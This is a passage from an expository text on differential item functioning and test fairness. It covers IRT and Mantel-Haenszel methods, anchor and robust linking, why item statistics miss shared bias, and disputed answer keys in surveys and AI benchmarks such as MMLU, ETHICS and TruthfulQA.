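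The area has two weaknesses. It is infinite if c differs between the groups, because the gap between the curves never closes at the low end. Raju advised using Lord's chi-square in that case. The area also includes ability levels that nobody may have. In Raju's example, a very hard item has difficulties of 3.5 and 5.0 in the two groups. Its signed area is 1.2 over the whole scale but only about −0.1 between θ = −3 and θ = 3, the range that includes nearly everybody.

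Weighting the area by the distribution of ability solves both problems. If ability is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the weighted area in the worked example is about 0.16. The focal group's chance of success is therefore about 16 percentage points lower on average. This figure is similar to the standardization index.

For the unweighted area, Cichrová and colleagues propose cutoffs that match the ETS categories. They multiply the area by a, and call DIF moderate if the result is at least 0.426 and large if it is at least 0.638. The worked item has a result of 0.8, so its DIF is large. With a = 0.5, the same shift in difficulty would give 0.4, which is negligible, because shifting a flatter curve sideways changes people's chances of answering correctly less.

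### Why the groups need a common scale

All these comparisons assume that θ = 0 means the same ability in both groups. Fitting the model to each group separately doesn't guarantee this. If the software sets each group's average ability to 0, any real difference between those averages shows up as a difference in item difficulties.

Suppose the focal group's true average is 0.5 below the reference group's, with the same spread. Every item then looks 0.5 harder when measured from the focal group's own average. Here are the difficulties of the worked item and four invented items without DIF, estimated separately for each group.

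| Item | Reference group | Focal group, own scale | Difference | Difference after linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Worked item | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

A naive comparison would flag all five items. Linking the scales means finding numbers A and B that convert the focal group's parameters to the reference group's scale:

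b* = A·b + B and a* = a / A

Converting ability in the same way, θ* = A·θ + B, leaves every predicted chance of success unchanged. In the table, A = 1 and B = −0.5. The analyst can work out these values from items 1 to 4 if those items are known to be free of DIF.

The analyst can't tell from the answers alone which items those are. Trusting the worked item instead and subtracting 1.3 would make that item appear free of DIF and make the other four look 0.8 easier for the focal group. Gabriel Wallin and Qi Huang use a similar five-item example in their 2026 review, *Differential Item Functioning*, to show that both versions predict exactly the same answers. The versions differ only in how much of the gap is attributed to ability rather than to the items. If every item were harder for the focal group by the same amount, the data would look the same as if that group were less able.

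Wright and Stone describe a case in which the choice depends on the purpose of the test. Second and third graders took the same arithmetic test, and two items stood apart when the difficulties were plotted. Both required subtraction with regrouping (borrowing from the next column), which most of the second graders had not yet learned. Wright and Stone call the two items biased, but only if the test is meant to measure addition and subtraction without regrouping. A school that wanted to test subtraction in general would have good reason to keep them.

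### Regularized and robust methods

Two newer families of methods find the common scale without a list of trusted items. Both assume that most items have little or no DIF.

Regularized methods, such as the lasso, let every item have DIF but charge for it. If δ is an item's DIF, the software minimizes

−log-likelihood + λ × Σ|δ|

where λ sets the price. Small effects that barely improve the fit shrink to exactly zero, and those items then serve as the anchors. In the table, the DIF sizes add up to 0.8 if items 1 to 4 are sound and to 3.2 if only the worked item is, so the penalty favors the first version. But if three of the five items were 0.8 harder for the focal group, the correct version would cost 2.4 and the wrong one only 1.6. The method would then flag the two sound items.

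Another drawback of the lasso is that it uses the same answers to choose the anchors and to estimate the DIF, so ordinary p-values are not valid. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021), by Chen, Li and colleagues, instead picks the scale on which the DIF sizes have the smallest total, and derives valid p-values and confidence intervals for each item on that scale. They prove that this method picks the right scale when all items have the same discrimination and more than half of them are free of DIF.

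In *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, Peter Halpin (2024) treats items with DIF as outliers. Each item gives its own estimate of how far apart the two scales are. In the table, four items give 0.5 and one gives 1.3. Using their average, 0.66, would leave each of the four sound items with a spurious DIF of −0.16, while using the median, 0.5, would leave them with none. Halpin's method starts from a robust value such as the median, gives items less weight the further they lie from it, and gives no weight to items beyond a cutoff. The cutoff depends on the precision of each item's estimate, and Halpin sets it so that about 5% of sound items will be flagged by chance. His free software package, *robustDIF*, carries out the calculation.

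Halpin tested the method on simulated 16-item tests with 500 people per group, in which all the DIF items were harder for the same group by the same amount. With few DIF items, it performed about as well as Mantel-Haenszel, the likelihood-ratio test and a lasso method. As the number of DIF items grew, the other three got steadily worse, while Halpin's method continued to perform well until nearly half of the items had DIF. When exactly half had DIF, no method could identify from the answers which half was free of it.

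This robustness comes with some loss of sensitivity. When only one item had DIF, the likelihood-ratio test was usually better at detecting it, especially when the DIF was in discrimination. Halpin recommends his method for samples of at least 350 per group.

Halpin also applied the method to ten questions from a UNICEF survey of child development, with 412 children in Fiji and 978 in Vietnam. It flagged six items for a difference in difficulty, while the likelihood-ratio test flagged eight. Six out of ten is more than the half that the theory allows. Halpin argues that the result is still usable because the DIF ran in both directions and the calculation had one clear solution. That is plausible, but we don't know which items in real data truly have DIF, so we can't tell which list is more accurate.

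### IRT or Mantel-Haenszel?

| | Mantel-Haenszel | IRT |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as equally able | People with the same or similar test scores | People with the same estimated ability |
| Main assumptions | The score measures the same ability in both groups, and the odds ratio is similar at all score levels | One ability accounts for the answers, the curves have the assumed shape, and the scales are correctly linked |
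| People needed per group | About 200 | Often several hundred, and more if c must be estimated |
| Result for each item | One odds ratio | A curve for each group, with separate differences in a and b |

The Mantel-Haenszel method doesn't assume a particular item curve, but matching on the total score is exact only under the Rasch model, as Wallin and Huang point out. If items differ in discrimination and the groups differ in average ability, an unbiased item can show some DIF.

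IRT avoids that problem, but a curve of the wrong shape can create apparent DIF. Wallin and Huang cite a study of TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, in which some of the apparent DIF between countries disappeared when the researchers allowed asymmetric curves. Switching from total scores to a single θ also doesn't improve the matching on a benchmark that mixes several subjects.

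More elaborate models don't always detect more DIF. In Halpin's simulation of tests with many DIF items, Mantel-Haenszel had fewer false alarms than the likelihood-ratio test and detected more of the real DIF. However, the simulated DIF was all uniform, which is the kind Mantel-Haenszel detects best.

Mantel-Haenszel is the sensible choice for a first screen of a long test. IRT is worth the extra work when the analyst wants to know at which ability levels the groups' item curves differ, or when respondents answered different but overlapping sets of items and their total scores are not comparable. Both methods need far more respondents than a leaderboard of a few dozen AI models provides.

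## Why item statistics cannot show that a whole test is fair

The Mantel-Haenszel method and IRT both judge an item against the rest of the test, so neither can detect a bias that all the items share. The argument runs as follows:

1. To find DIF, the analyst compares people of equal ability, but judges their ability from the same test.
2. A bias in every item lowers the focal group's total scores as well as its results on each item.
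3. The analyst therefore compares focal-group members with less able people from the reference group. The two do equally well on each item, and no DIF appears.

Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989) conclude in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing* that the usual methods detect "only item bias relative to overall test bias". They quote L. Burrill, who wrote in a 1982 handbook that all the statistical procedures devised so far were "relative" methods. For Burrill, a flagged item is one that doesn't fit with the items around it. Rejecting such items makes a test more uniform, but not necessarily fairer.

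Shapiro had advised the insurance company that brought the Golden Rule lawsuit over a licensing exam, and Slutsky and Watt belonged to the law firm that represented it. But the point doesn't depend on which side they were on. In *A Different View on DIF*, Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010) derive it from the mathematics of the Rasch model and note that psychometricians have long known it.

### Ten items, two groups of equal ability

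Suppose ten items follow the Rasch model and two groups have the same distribution of ability, but every item is one logit harder for the focal group. A logit is the unit of log odds, so this divides the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. If the items all have difficulty 0 for the reference group, a reference-group member with ability 0 gets 5 of the 10 right on average, while an equally able focal-group member gets about 2.7 right.

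Suppose two groups are equally able, but a test has ten equally hard items and each is one logit harder for the focal group. A focal-group member then needs one logit more ability than a reference-group member to average 5. But the analyst matches people on scores, and two people who average 5, one from each group, both have a 50% chance on every item. No item shows DIF, so the analyst wrongly concludes that the focal group is one logit less able. A larger sample would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

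Now suppose only four of the ten items are one logit harder for the focal group, so the average difference is 0.4 logits. Software that links the two scales by setting the average item difficulty to zero in each group subtracts this 0.4 from every item's difference. The four biased items then look 0.6 logits harder for the focal group, and the six fair ones look 0.4 logits easier. On the ETS scale, the biased items' true difference of one logit is −2.35, far into category C, but the estimated 0.6 logits is −1.41, in category B.

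| Biased items out of ten | Biased items look harder by | Fair items look easier by | Focal group looks less able by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0 | no fair items | 1.0 |

If seven of a test's ten items are biased, the three fair items deviate most. An analyst who dropped the three most suspicious items would remove all the fair ones, and the seven biased items left would pass every later check.

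Andrich and Hagquist (2012), in *Real and Artificial Differential Item Functioning*, call the false effect in the fair items "artificial DIF" and show that the Mantel-Haenszel method produces it too. Among people with a total score of 5, the proportions correct on the ten items must add up to 5 in both groups, so if the focal group does worse on one item, it has to do better on others.

Bias can stay hidden even if it varies somewhat across items. If it ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 logits with an average of 1, the analyst sees only the deviations from the average, which are at most 0.2 logits.

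Humphry and Montuoro (2021) demonstrate the effect in *The Rasch Model Cannot Reveal Systematic Differential Item Functioning in Single Tests*, using real answers from 806 boys and 798 girls who took a reasoning test in Australian secondary schools. After dropping eight poorly discriminating items, they analyzed the nonverbal and verbal items separately, and then each set as part of the whole test. They counted how many items favored each sex at equal estimated ability, however small the difference.

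| Items | Ability estimated from | Favored boys | Favored girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 nonverbal | The nonverbal items | 16 | 17 |
| 34 nonverbal | All 64 items | 22 | 12 |
| 30 verbal | The verbal items | 13 | 16 |
| 30 verbal | All 64 items | 6 | 23 |

The students' answers were the same in both analyses. When the nonverbal items were analyzed alone, the boys' advantage appeared only as a higher average ability, by about 0.26 logits. Neither analysis shows whether the boys were better at nonverbal reasoning or the items favored them for some irrelevant reason. Humphry and Montuoro acknowledge that adding the verbal items also changes what the test measures.

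### How item selection can entrench a bias

Test developers also look at the item-total correlation, which measures how strongly success on an item is related to the total score. They prefer items with high values and usually consider those below about 0.3 weak. Shapiro and colleagues argue that this preference can make a biased test steadily more biased.

In one example, 80 of 100 items measure a trait farly. The other 20 also measure it, but they favor group A. The groups do equally well on the 80 fair items, so group A gets higher totals only because of the other 20. The total score therefore reflects both the trait and group membership, and only the biased items also reflect both. These items tend to correlate most strongly with the total score, so the developer reuses them. The developer drops items that favor group B because their correlations are lower, and each new version of the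 test favors group A more.

Shapiro and colleagues write that the pattern of correlations "must be true", which is too strong. Favoring a group raises an item's covariance with the total, but it also adds variance to the item that has nothing to do with the trait, and this lowers the correlation. A simple model shows which effect is larger. Let each item score be the trait plus random error, with a small bonus for group A on m of the n items. Let ρ be the correlation between any two fair items. If the groups have equal ability, the biased items have the higher item-total correlations when

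2m > 1 + (n − 1)ρ

With 100 items and ρ = 0.1, this requires at least six biased items. Twenty are more than enough, but a single biased item would have a slightly lower correlation than the fair ones, so the developer would tend to drop it.

Even with 20 biased items, their correlation with the total score is only slightly higher than that of the fair items. If the bonus is half of an item's standard deviation, the biased items correlate at about 0.35 with the total and the fair ones at about 0.33. With 1,000 test takers, the standard error of such a correlation is about 0.03, which is larger than this difference. Ordinary differences in item quality could also easily outweigh the effect of the bias.

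The argument can also fail if group B is more able than group A, or if other items favor group B enough to cancel the effect on the total. Calculating the correlations within each group removes the problem. DIF screening would catch many of the 20 items at the start, because they are a minority, but it would become less useful as their share grew. The effect is therefore real, but it requires a sizable set of items that favor the same group and a developer who ignores group membership.

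### Anchors, purification and outside criteria

Anchor items are the most direct answer to the relativity problem. An anchor works if someone knows, from its content or from earlier research, that it is equally hard for both groups. If all ten items share a bias, any anchor chosen from them is biased too, and using it makes the other nine look fair.

Bechger and colleagues show how much can depend on the choice of anchor items. In their invented example, primary and secondary pupils take three arithmetic items. Items 2 and 3 have the same difficulty relative to each other in both groups, but item 1's difficulty relative to them differs between the groups. One analyst anchors on items 2 and 3 because they are the largest consistent set. Another anchors on item 1, a plain subtraction, because content experts expect all pupils to find it easy. The two analyses fit the data equally well, but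 with a fixed pass mark, about half of one group passes in the first and about 10% in the second.

Purification selects the anchor items from the data. The analyst drops flagged items from the matching score, as ETS does, and repeats this until the list of flagged items stops changing. This can work if four of the ten items are biased. Once those four are dropped, the matching score contains only the six fair items, and the biased items show their full one-logit effect. If seven items are biased, the procedure is likely to end up using the biased items as the standard.

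Chen and colleagues observe that purification assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that most items are free of DIF. Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, call this assumption an opinion that no data can prove or refute. Under this assumption, the same item can count as faulty in a test where items of its kind are a minority and as sound in a test where they are the majority.

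Correcting items one at a time, starting with the largest effect, can still change the result a great deal. In *Recent advances in analysis of differential item functioning in health research*, Hagquist and Andrich (2017) analyzed 11,068 Swedish ninth graders' answers to eight questions about headaches, low mood and similar complaints. The first analysis flagged five items for differential item functioning (DIF). Girls reported more problems than expected on three of them, and boys did on the other two. Hagquist and Andrich then gave the item with the largest effect separate parameters for boys and girls, reran the analysis, and repeated these steps. The two items on which boys had reported more problems than expected no longer showed DIF, but a question about irritability that had not been flagged now did. The estimated gap between boys and girls shrank from 0.578 to 0.359 logits.

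This is plausible, but it depends on the rule that the item with the largest DIF is the one with real DIF. A note added to Luppescu's *Real and Artifical DIF Detection Examined* says that a different reference point can give a different item the largest DIF. Hagquist and Andrich themselves say that analysts should also use outside information about the cause before correcting an item.

Small departures from the "most items are fair" assumption do little harm. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), a study of country rankings in school assessments, tested this in a simulation where the supposedly fair items had small random DIF. The proposed method still outperformed the other methods when these effects stayed within 0.2 of zero, but lost its advantage when they reached 0.3. The effects largely canceled out because they ran in both directions, which would not happen with a bias that all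 the items share.

An analyst can also match people on something outside the test, such as job performance. Bias in all ten items would then show up as DIF in each of them. This assumes the outside measure is fair and reflects the same ability. Shapiro and colleagues doubt that licensing exams have such a measure, because employers can rate only people who passed and were hired, and supervisors may be biased too.

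### Testing pairs of items

Bechger and Maris propose giving up the search for individual faulty items. The data don't determine how hard an item is for a group, but they do determine how much harder it is than another item. The test therefore takes the difference in difficulty between items i and j in each group and compares the two differences:

z = [(b_i − b_j)_focal − (b_i − b_j)_reference] / standard error

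In the example with four biased items, the ten items form 45 pairs. In 24 of them, one item is fair and the other biased, and the groups differ by the full logit. The other 21 pairs match two fair or two biased items and show no difference. The analyst finds a cluster of six items and a cluster of four without an anchor, but the statistics don't show which cluster is fair. If all ten items share the bias, none of the 45 pairs shows a difference, and the analyst finds only one cluster.

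Bechger and Maris analyzed six test items that 2,768 Dutch trainee teachers had answered, comparing those with a vocational education and those without. Three standard methods flagged the same four items. After Bechger and Maris removed two of these, the other two no longer showed DIF, but an item the methods had not flagged before now did. Removing the two items had changed the standard against which the methods judged the rest. The pair test helps explain this change by suggesting that the items form three clusters: the newly flagged item alone, the two removed items, and the other three.

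In another data set, 12-year-olds took 15 reasoning items either on paper or on a computer. The items appeared to fall into clusters of seven, five and three. If they did, no cluster contained a majority, so purification's assumption that most items are unbiased could not be used to choose the unbiased cluster.

The pair test assumes that the Rasch model fits within each group, and it needs large samples. In Bechger and Maris's simulations, samples of fewer than 500 people per group were too small to detect even moderate differences. They also concede that the test seems of little value to practitioners who want a list of faulty items.

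### A benchmark whose keys come from one source

Suppose all 1,000 answer keys in a medical benchmark come from one country's licensing board, and the developer compares models trained mainly on that country's textbooks with models trained mainly on another country's. The bias that a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can detect depends on how many items would have different answers under the two medical traditions.

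If 100 such items in a test of 1,000 are each one logit harder for the second group of models, they look 0.9 logits harder after scaling to the average, and would stand out with enough models. If there are 800, they look only 0.2 logits harder, while the 200 uncontested items look 0.8 logits easier. Most of the flagged items would then have sound answer keys. A method based on the assumption that most items are fair would even use the 800 as its standard.

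Medicine is probably closer to the first case, since doctors in different countries agree on most of it. A benchmark of moral judgment whose answer keys all follow the majority view in one country could be much closer to the second. A DIF analysis that flags no items in that benchmark is not evidence that the keys are neutral.

The developer could add items with answer keys from the other country's board, much as Humphry and Montuoro added verbal items to nonverbal ones. If each group of models did relatively better on its own country's items, the developer would learn that the two sets of keys differ, but not which set is right. Items whose answers anyone can check, such as dose calculations, might serve as anchors. But they would have to measure the same ability as the rest of the benchmark, and a model can be good at arithmetic but poor at diagnosis.

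## When an answer key favors one perspective

If all of a benchmark's keys come from one country's licensing board, they favor that country's doctors only on questions where medical traditions disagree, and only if the benchmark is supposed to test medicine in general. More exactly, a key favors a perspective when three conditions hold:

1. Competent respondents give more than one answer to the item.
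2. Their answers depend on a convention, belief or value that is more common in one group than in another.
3. The construct gives no reason to prefer the keyed answer.

Response data can help establish the first two conditions. The third depends on the benchmark's purpose, so statistics can't establish it.

### Four kinds of disputed key

Some disputed keys are simply wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) cites an item from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, in which Marin and his neighbor Nancy each eat four apples a day. According to the key, they eat 150 apples in 30 days. The right answer is 240, which is not among the options in the multiple-choice version.

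Other keys present a local convention as universal. Americans usually call the street-level floor of a building the first floor, while the British call it the ground floor. A key that accepts only "first floor" marks the correct British answer wrong.

Benchmarks of moral judgment often use majority vote to set the correct answer to questions of value. If four of five annotators say it is wrong to move a healthy parent into a care home, "wrong" becomes the key, and anyone who shares the fifth annotator's view loses the point. A key can also be true even though many members of a group reject it, as with the statement that humans developed from earlier species.

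| Kind of key | Likely DIF | What to do with the item |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | Little or none, because able people in both groups miss the item | Correct the key or drop the item |
| Local convention presented as universal | DIF against people who use another convention, often larger among the well informed | Name the convention in the question, or accept both answers |
| Value judgment keyed by majority vote | DIF if the groups disagree more on this item than on the others | Ask what a named population believes, or remove the item from a test of ability |
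| True answer that a group rejects | DIF against that group, sometimes very large | Keep the key, and reword the question if the construct is knowledge and not belief |

Only the local convention and the majority vote can meet all three conditions. A plain error doesn't reflect anyone's perspective, and a true answer is clearly justified in a test of knowledge. The construct can also justify a convention or a majority view, as when "first floor" is the key in a test of American English.

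The size of an item's DIF is a poor guide to whether its answer key is wrong. The item with the most DIF on a test can have a correct key, and an item with a wrong key can show no DIF at all. An item with a wrong key can also show DIF for an unrelated reason, such as one family of models having trained on the benchmark's faulty answers.

### A second trait behind the answers

In 1993 Robin Shealy and William Stout gave a general explanation of DIF. A test is meant to measure an ability θ, but an item may also depend on a second trait, η (eta). In the earlier example of a mathematics item about a waiter's tip, θ is skill in arithmetic and η is familiarity with restaurant customs. The chance of a correct answer in group g is an average over all the people in that group who have ability θ:

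P_g(θ) = Σ P(θ, η) × (share of group g's members at θ who have that η)

If η varies continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Suppose that students with a certain skill in arithmetic answer the tip item correctly 80% of the time if they know the custom and 30% of the time if they don't. At that skill level, 90% of the reference group and 50% of the focal group know it. The pass rates are then

- reference group: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%
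- focal group: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

DIF thus requires that the item depend on η and that people with the same θ differ in η between the groups. Surprisingly, the groups as wholes don't have to differ in η at all. Let both traits have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation ρ within each group. The average η among group members with ability θ is

E(η | θ) = mean of η + ρ(θ − mean of θ)

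Now suppose both groups average 0 on η, while the reference group averages 0 on θ and the focal group averages −1. With ρ = 0.5, reference-group members at θ = 0 average 0 on η, but focal-group members at θ = 0 average 0.5. These focal-group members are well above their group's average on θ, so they tend to be above its average on η too. Any item that is easier for those with higher η will then favor the focal group.

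Whether such DIF is a fault depends on whether η belongs to the construct. Louis Roussos and Stout later called a second trait auxiliary if the test is meant to measure it and a nuisance if it isn't. Knowledge of restaurant customs is a nuisance in an arithmetic test. Geometry is auxiliary in a mathematics test that consists mostly of algebra, so a geometry item with DIF should normally stay.

Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, provide large-scale evidence that much DIF in school tests is auxiliary. They trained a language model, DeBERTa, to predict an item's DIF from its wording alone, using 42,180 English and mathematics items that students in 20 US states and territories had answered between 2013 and 2023. About 80% of the items were used for training and 10% for the final test. R² is the share of the variation in DIF between items that the predictions accounted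 for.

| Focal and reference groups | R² | Rough share of DIF variance due to sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Female and male | .32 | 27% |
| Asian and white | .20 | 41% |
| Hispanic and white | .16 | 40% |
| Lower and higher socioeconomic status | .12 | 48% |
| Black and white | .11 | 61% |
| Students with and without disabilities | .11 | 51% |
| English learners and other students | .08 | 17% |
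| Native American and white | .04 | Nearly all |

The last column compares the average squared standard error of the DIF estimates with their variance. Sampling error is random, so no model can predict it from an item's wording. For the Native American group, with an average of 166 students per item, sampling error made up almost all of the variance, which left almost nothing to predict. The result for English learners is harder to explain, because their DIF estimates contained little noise. One possible reason is that the model never saw the reading passages that went with 37% of the items.

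Maeda and Lu then used a method called SHAP to find the words that contributed most to each prediction. Words such as "summarize", "narrator" and "feelings" were associated with items that favored girls, and "rounded", "growth" and "nearest" with items that favored boys. "Multiplication", "quotient" and "equation" were associated with items that favored Black students over white students with equal scores. Most of these words name skills that the tests are supposed to cover. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same total score, and that because there are fewer writing items than other items, only the writing items get flagged.

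Some words don't fit this explanation. The names "Aaron" and "John" were associated with items that favored white students over Black students, and "Karen" with items that favored white students over Asian students. The construct doesn't require those names, so they deserve a closer look, though the associations are only correlations and a few came from unstable predictions. Item writers had also followed fairness guidelines, which probably removed the most obvious cases of bias before anyone measured DIF. Because the model did not receive the answer keys, its predictions can help reviewers find a topic or phrase to examine, but they can't show that a key is wrong.

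### Evolution and the Big Bang

In the best-documented case of DIF in an item with a factually correct key, η is a religious belief. Since 2006, the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, has included a set of science questions sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. Two of the true-or-false items are that present-day humans "developed from earlier species of animals" and that the universe started with "a huge explosion". The key for both is "true". Roos notes in *Contested Knowledge Competing Truth Claims at the Intersection of Science and Religion* that "don't know" counts as wrong. So someone who would rather not take a side scores the same as someone who has never heard of evolution.

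Roos compared several explanations for the answers to the 13 questions. In the simplest, science knowledge alone accounts for all of them. A more complex one separates the physical sciences from the life sciences and adds a factor for rejecting mainstream science. To check whether this factor was religious, Roos added a question about whether the Bible is literally true. *Measuring science or religion?* concludes that the evolution and Big Bang items measure a religious outlook, the "Young Earth Worldview", more than they measure scientific knowledge. The result held in seven samples.

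A factor analysis of this kind shows which answers go together, but it doesn't compare religious and nonreligious people with equal knowledge of science. In *Climate Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, Kahan made that comparison with about 2,000 American adults. He measured their science comprehension with an 18-item scale covering scientific facts, numerical reasoning and the habit of checking an intuitive answer. Among people with average comprehension, about 80% of the less religious and about 30% of the more religious gave the keyed answer on evolution.

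That is an odds ratio of about 9.3 at this level of comprehension, which would be a D-DIF of about −5.2 on the ETS scale, more than three times the minimum for category C. The DIF is also non-uniform. Among the more religious, the chance of giving the keyed answer fell slightly as comprehension rose. People at about the 98th percentile of comprehension had a 70% chance of solving a hard problem about what a positive mammogram means, but the more religious among them had only a 25% chance of giving the keyed answer on evolution. The two groups performed alike at equal comprehension on the mammogram problem and on questions about electrons and nitrogen.

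Humans did develop from earlier species, so the answer key is correct however people respond to the survey. The DIF shows that a "false" answer from a religious respondent is weak evidence of ignorance.

Changing the wording tests this interpretation. In 2012, half of the respondents to the General Social Survey received versions that began "According to the theory of evolution" or "According to astronomers". With these words added, the share answering "true" rose from 48% to 72% on evolution and from 39% to 60% on the Big Bang, according to *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014* from the National Center for Science Education, which campaigns for the teaching of evolution. In Kahan's data, the same opening words largely closed the gap between more and less religious people.

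Rewording an item so that more people answer correctly doesn't necessarily improve it, since the new words may give the answer away. The National Science Board's *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018) therefore examined how closely answers to each version were related to people's other factual knowledge. For each version, it compared the people who answered correctly with those who answered incorrectly by their scores on nine other factual questions.

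| Version | Difference in score on the other nine questions |
|---|---|
| Evolution, original | 1.1 |
| Evolution, "According to the theory of evolution" | 1.7 |
| Evolution of elephants | 1.0 |
| Big Bang, original | 1.3 |
| Big Bang, "According to astronomers" | 1.7 |
| "The universe is expanding" | 1.0 |

The prefixed versions are better indicators of factual knowledge. The evolution question also became easier with the prefix, but this explains little of its improvement. If knowledge is normally distributed, moving from 48% to 72% correct would by itself raise the difference from 1.1 to only about 1.15. The elephant question was no better than the original, even though it avoids human origins.

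Hodson, Bourne and colleagues (2026), in *Conflation between knowledge and acceptance may contribute to the knowledge gap*, found a smaller effect at a religious university in the western United States. In their study, 384 biology students rated their agreement with five statements about evolution, and 385 others rated the same statements prefaced by "According to science". The preface raised the average score from 23.2 to 24.2 out of 30. These students were already scoring fairly high, and agreement on a six-point scale isn't quite the same as a right or wrong answer. The researchers also varied the wording by class section, not by student, although the two groups accepted evolution to the same degree.

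Their separate national survey also shows how a bias shared by all the items can stay hidden. Nonreligious respondents averaged 24.0 on the evolution statements, while Jewish and Christian respondents averaged 21.9. A test of measurement invariance, the factor-analysis equivalent of a DIF analysis, showed no problem with the items. But all the items were about evolution. If religious belief lowers agreement with each by a similar amount, the whole difference will look like a difference in knowledge in the test.

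Rewording doesn't remove every difference between the groups. *Religiosity predicts negative attitudes towards science and lower levels of science literacy* excluded seven contested questions out of 15, including those on evolution and the Big Bang, and still found the relationship in its title. Kahan also found a modest negative correlation (−0.17) between religiosity and science comprehension. This remaining gap is impact, not further evidence of bias.

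The National Science Board left both items out of its 2010 report. Officials called them "flawed indicators of scientific knowledge", according to Physics Today's *A fresh look required for S&T indicators survey* (2010). Critics objected, and the board has discussed the items in every edition since 2012. It still leaves them out of its measure of scientific literacy, according to NCSE's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2020*.

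That decision is reasonable for a measure of what people know, and the prefixed versions would be a reasonable replacement. A survey of how far the public accepts scientific findings should keep the original evolution item, because the survey is meant to measure belief. A benchmark that tests whether language models make true statements should keep it too. The Big Bang item is also poorly worded, because cosmologists describe an expansion of space and not an explosion within it. A very well-informed respondent could therefore object to the item for reasons unrelated to religion.

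### Keys in MMLU, ETHICS and TruthfulQA

For most benchmarks, nobody has run an analysis like Kahan's. The closest equivalent for MMLU is the set of cultural labels that Singh and colleagues collected. They report that 28% of sampled questions need cultural, regional or dialect knowledge, and that 84.9% of the questions requiring geographic knowledge concern North America or Europe. The labels record what a respondent has to know, not whether someone from elsewhere would defend a different answer, so they can also miss a skewed key. For example, a medical question whose key follows one country's guidelines may get no label if the annotator assumes those guidelines apply everywhere.

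The clearest value judgments in MMLU are in its Moral Scenarios subject. Each item gives two short first-person stories, and the respondent has to say which describe something clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. The stories come from ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. Crowdworkers wrote the stories and others judged them. Hendrycks's team discarded stories on which the judges disagreed too much.

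When annotators set an answer key by majority vote, the key can depend on which population they come from and can hide disagreement within that population. Suppose that 80% of one population and 40% of another consider an act wrong. A majority of five annotators from the first population will choose "wrong" 94% of the time, although a fifth of that population disagrees. A majority of five from the second will choose "not wrong" 68% of the time. Discarding stories with low agreement removes many that divide the annotators' own population, but it keeps stories on which nearly all of the annotators agree and people elsewhere don't.

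The format of Moral Scenarios magnifies differences in moral opinion between groups, because a respondent has to match the key on both stories in an item to get it right. If one group agrees with the annotators on 95% of single stories and another on 85%, and the two judgments in each item are independent, the groups will get about 90% and 72% of the items right, so a 10-point difference in agreement becomes an 18-point difference in score.

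The instruction to apply American standards makes these answer keys defensible as long as developers treat the score as a measure of knowledge about American opinion. The ETHICS answer key is less defensible because its questions about ordinary moral judgments don't each name a population.

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote TruthfulQA's 817 questions and reference answers in 2021 to test whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. They count a statement as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so a claim that holds only within a religion or tradition counts as false. Most of the disputes this causes resemble the one about evolution. A believer in astrology, for example, will miss some items even though their keys are correct.

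But the questions also cover law, nutrition and economics, where experts disagree more often and the answer may depend on the country or the year. Lin, Hilton and Evans found that a human respondent answered 94% of a sample of questions truthfully. The other 6% could include human mistakes, faulty keys and honest disagreements, and the percentage doesn't show how many of each.

In 2024, Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained reward models, which score the responses of other models, on TruthfulQA and other datasets of true and false statements. These models tended to give higher scores to left-leaning political statements than to right-leaning ones. This could mean that some answer keys favor the left. It could also mean that true statements in these datasets share topics or a style with left-leaning ones, or that left-leaning positions are correct more often on the questions included. Someone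 would have to examine the keys one by one to decide between these explanations.

### When every item is a value judgment

Matching respondents on total score makes sense if a higher score means more ability, as it does on an anatomy test. On a test made up entirely of value judgments, the total score measures how often a respondent agrees with the people who set the answer key. Two people who both score 70 out of 100 agree with the key equally often, but they may not be equally good at moral reasoning.

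Suppose one group averages 90 on a moral test scored against annotators' answers, and another averages 70. Matching people at 70 pairs the first group's dissenters with typical members of the second. An item will show differential item functioning (DIF) if the second group disagrees with its key more, or less, than it usually does. If the second group's values differ from the annotators' by the same amount on every item, no item will show DIF, and the analyst will conclude that the group has less moral ability.

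Response data alone can't show which answer key for a test of value judgments is better. If an analyst reverses every key on a yes-or-no test of this kind, the two-parameter IRT model will fit the answers exactly as well as before. Every θ changes sign, so the best respondents become the worst. Every difficulty also changes sign, and each item's DIF keeps its size but favors the other group. The same is true of a yes-or-no anatomy test, but there the analyst could check a textbook to find out which version measures knowledge. For value judgments, the analyst would need a moral argument that one set of answers is better.

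DIF analysis is still useful here if the analyst stops treating θ as ability. Researchers who study attitudes treat θ as a position on a scale, for instance from permissive to strict, and use DIF to check whether an item reflects the same attitude in both groups. If a few value judgments appear among many factual questions, the analyst can instead match people on the factual questions and see where equally knowledgeable people disagree. Kahan's comparison worked because science comprehension is a real ability that he could measure without asking about evolution.

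### Searching for wrong keys with model responses

Land and Bikel looked for faulty keys without comparing groups. They collected answers from 114 language models, released between 2023 and 2026, to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks test science and mathematics with multiple-choice questions. In the other four, the respondent picks the best of two or more responses to a prompt, and the key marks one as the best.

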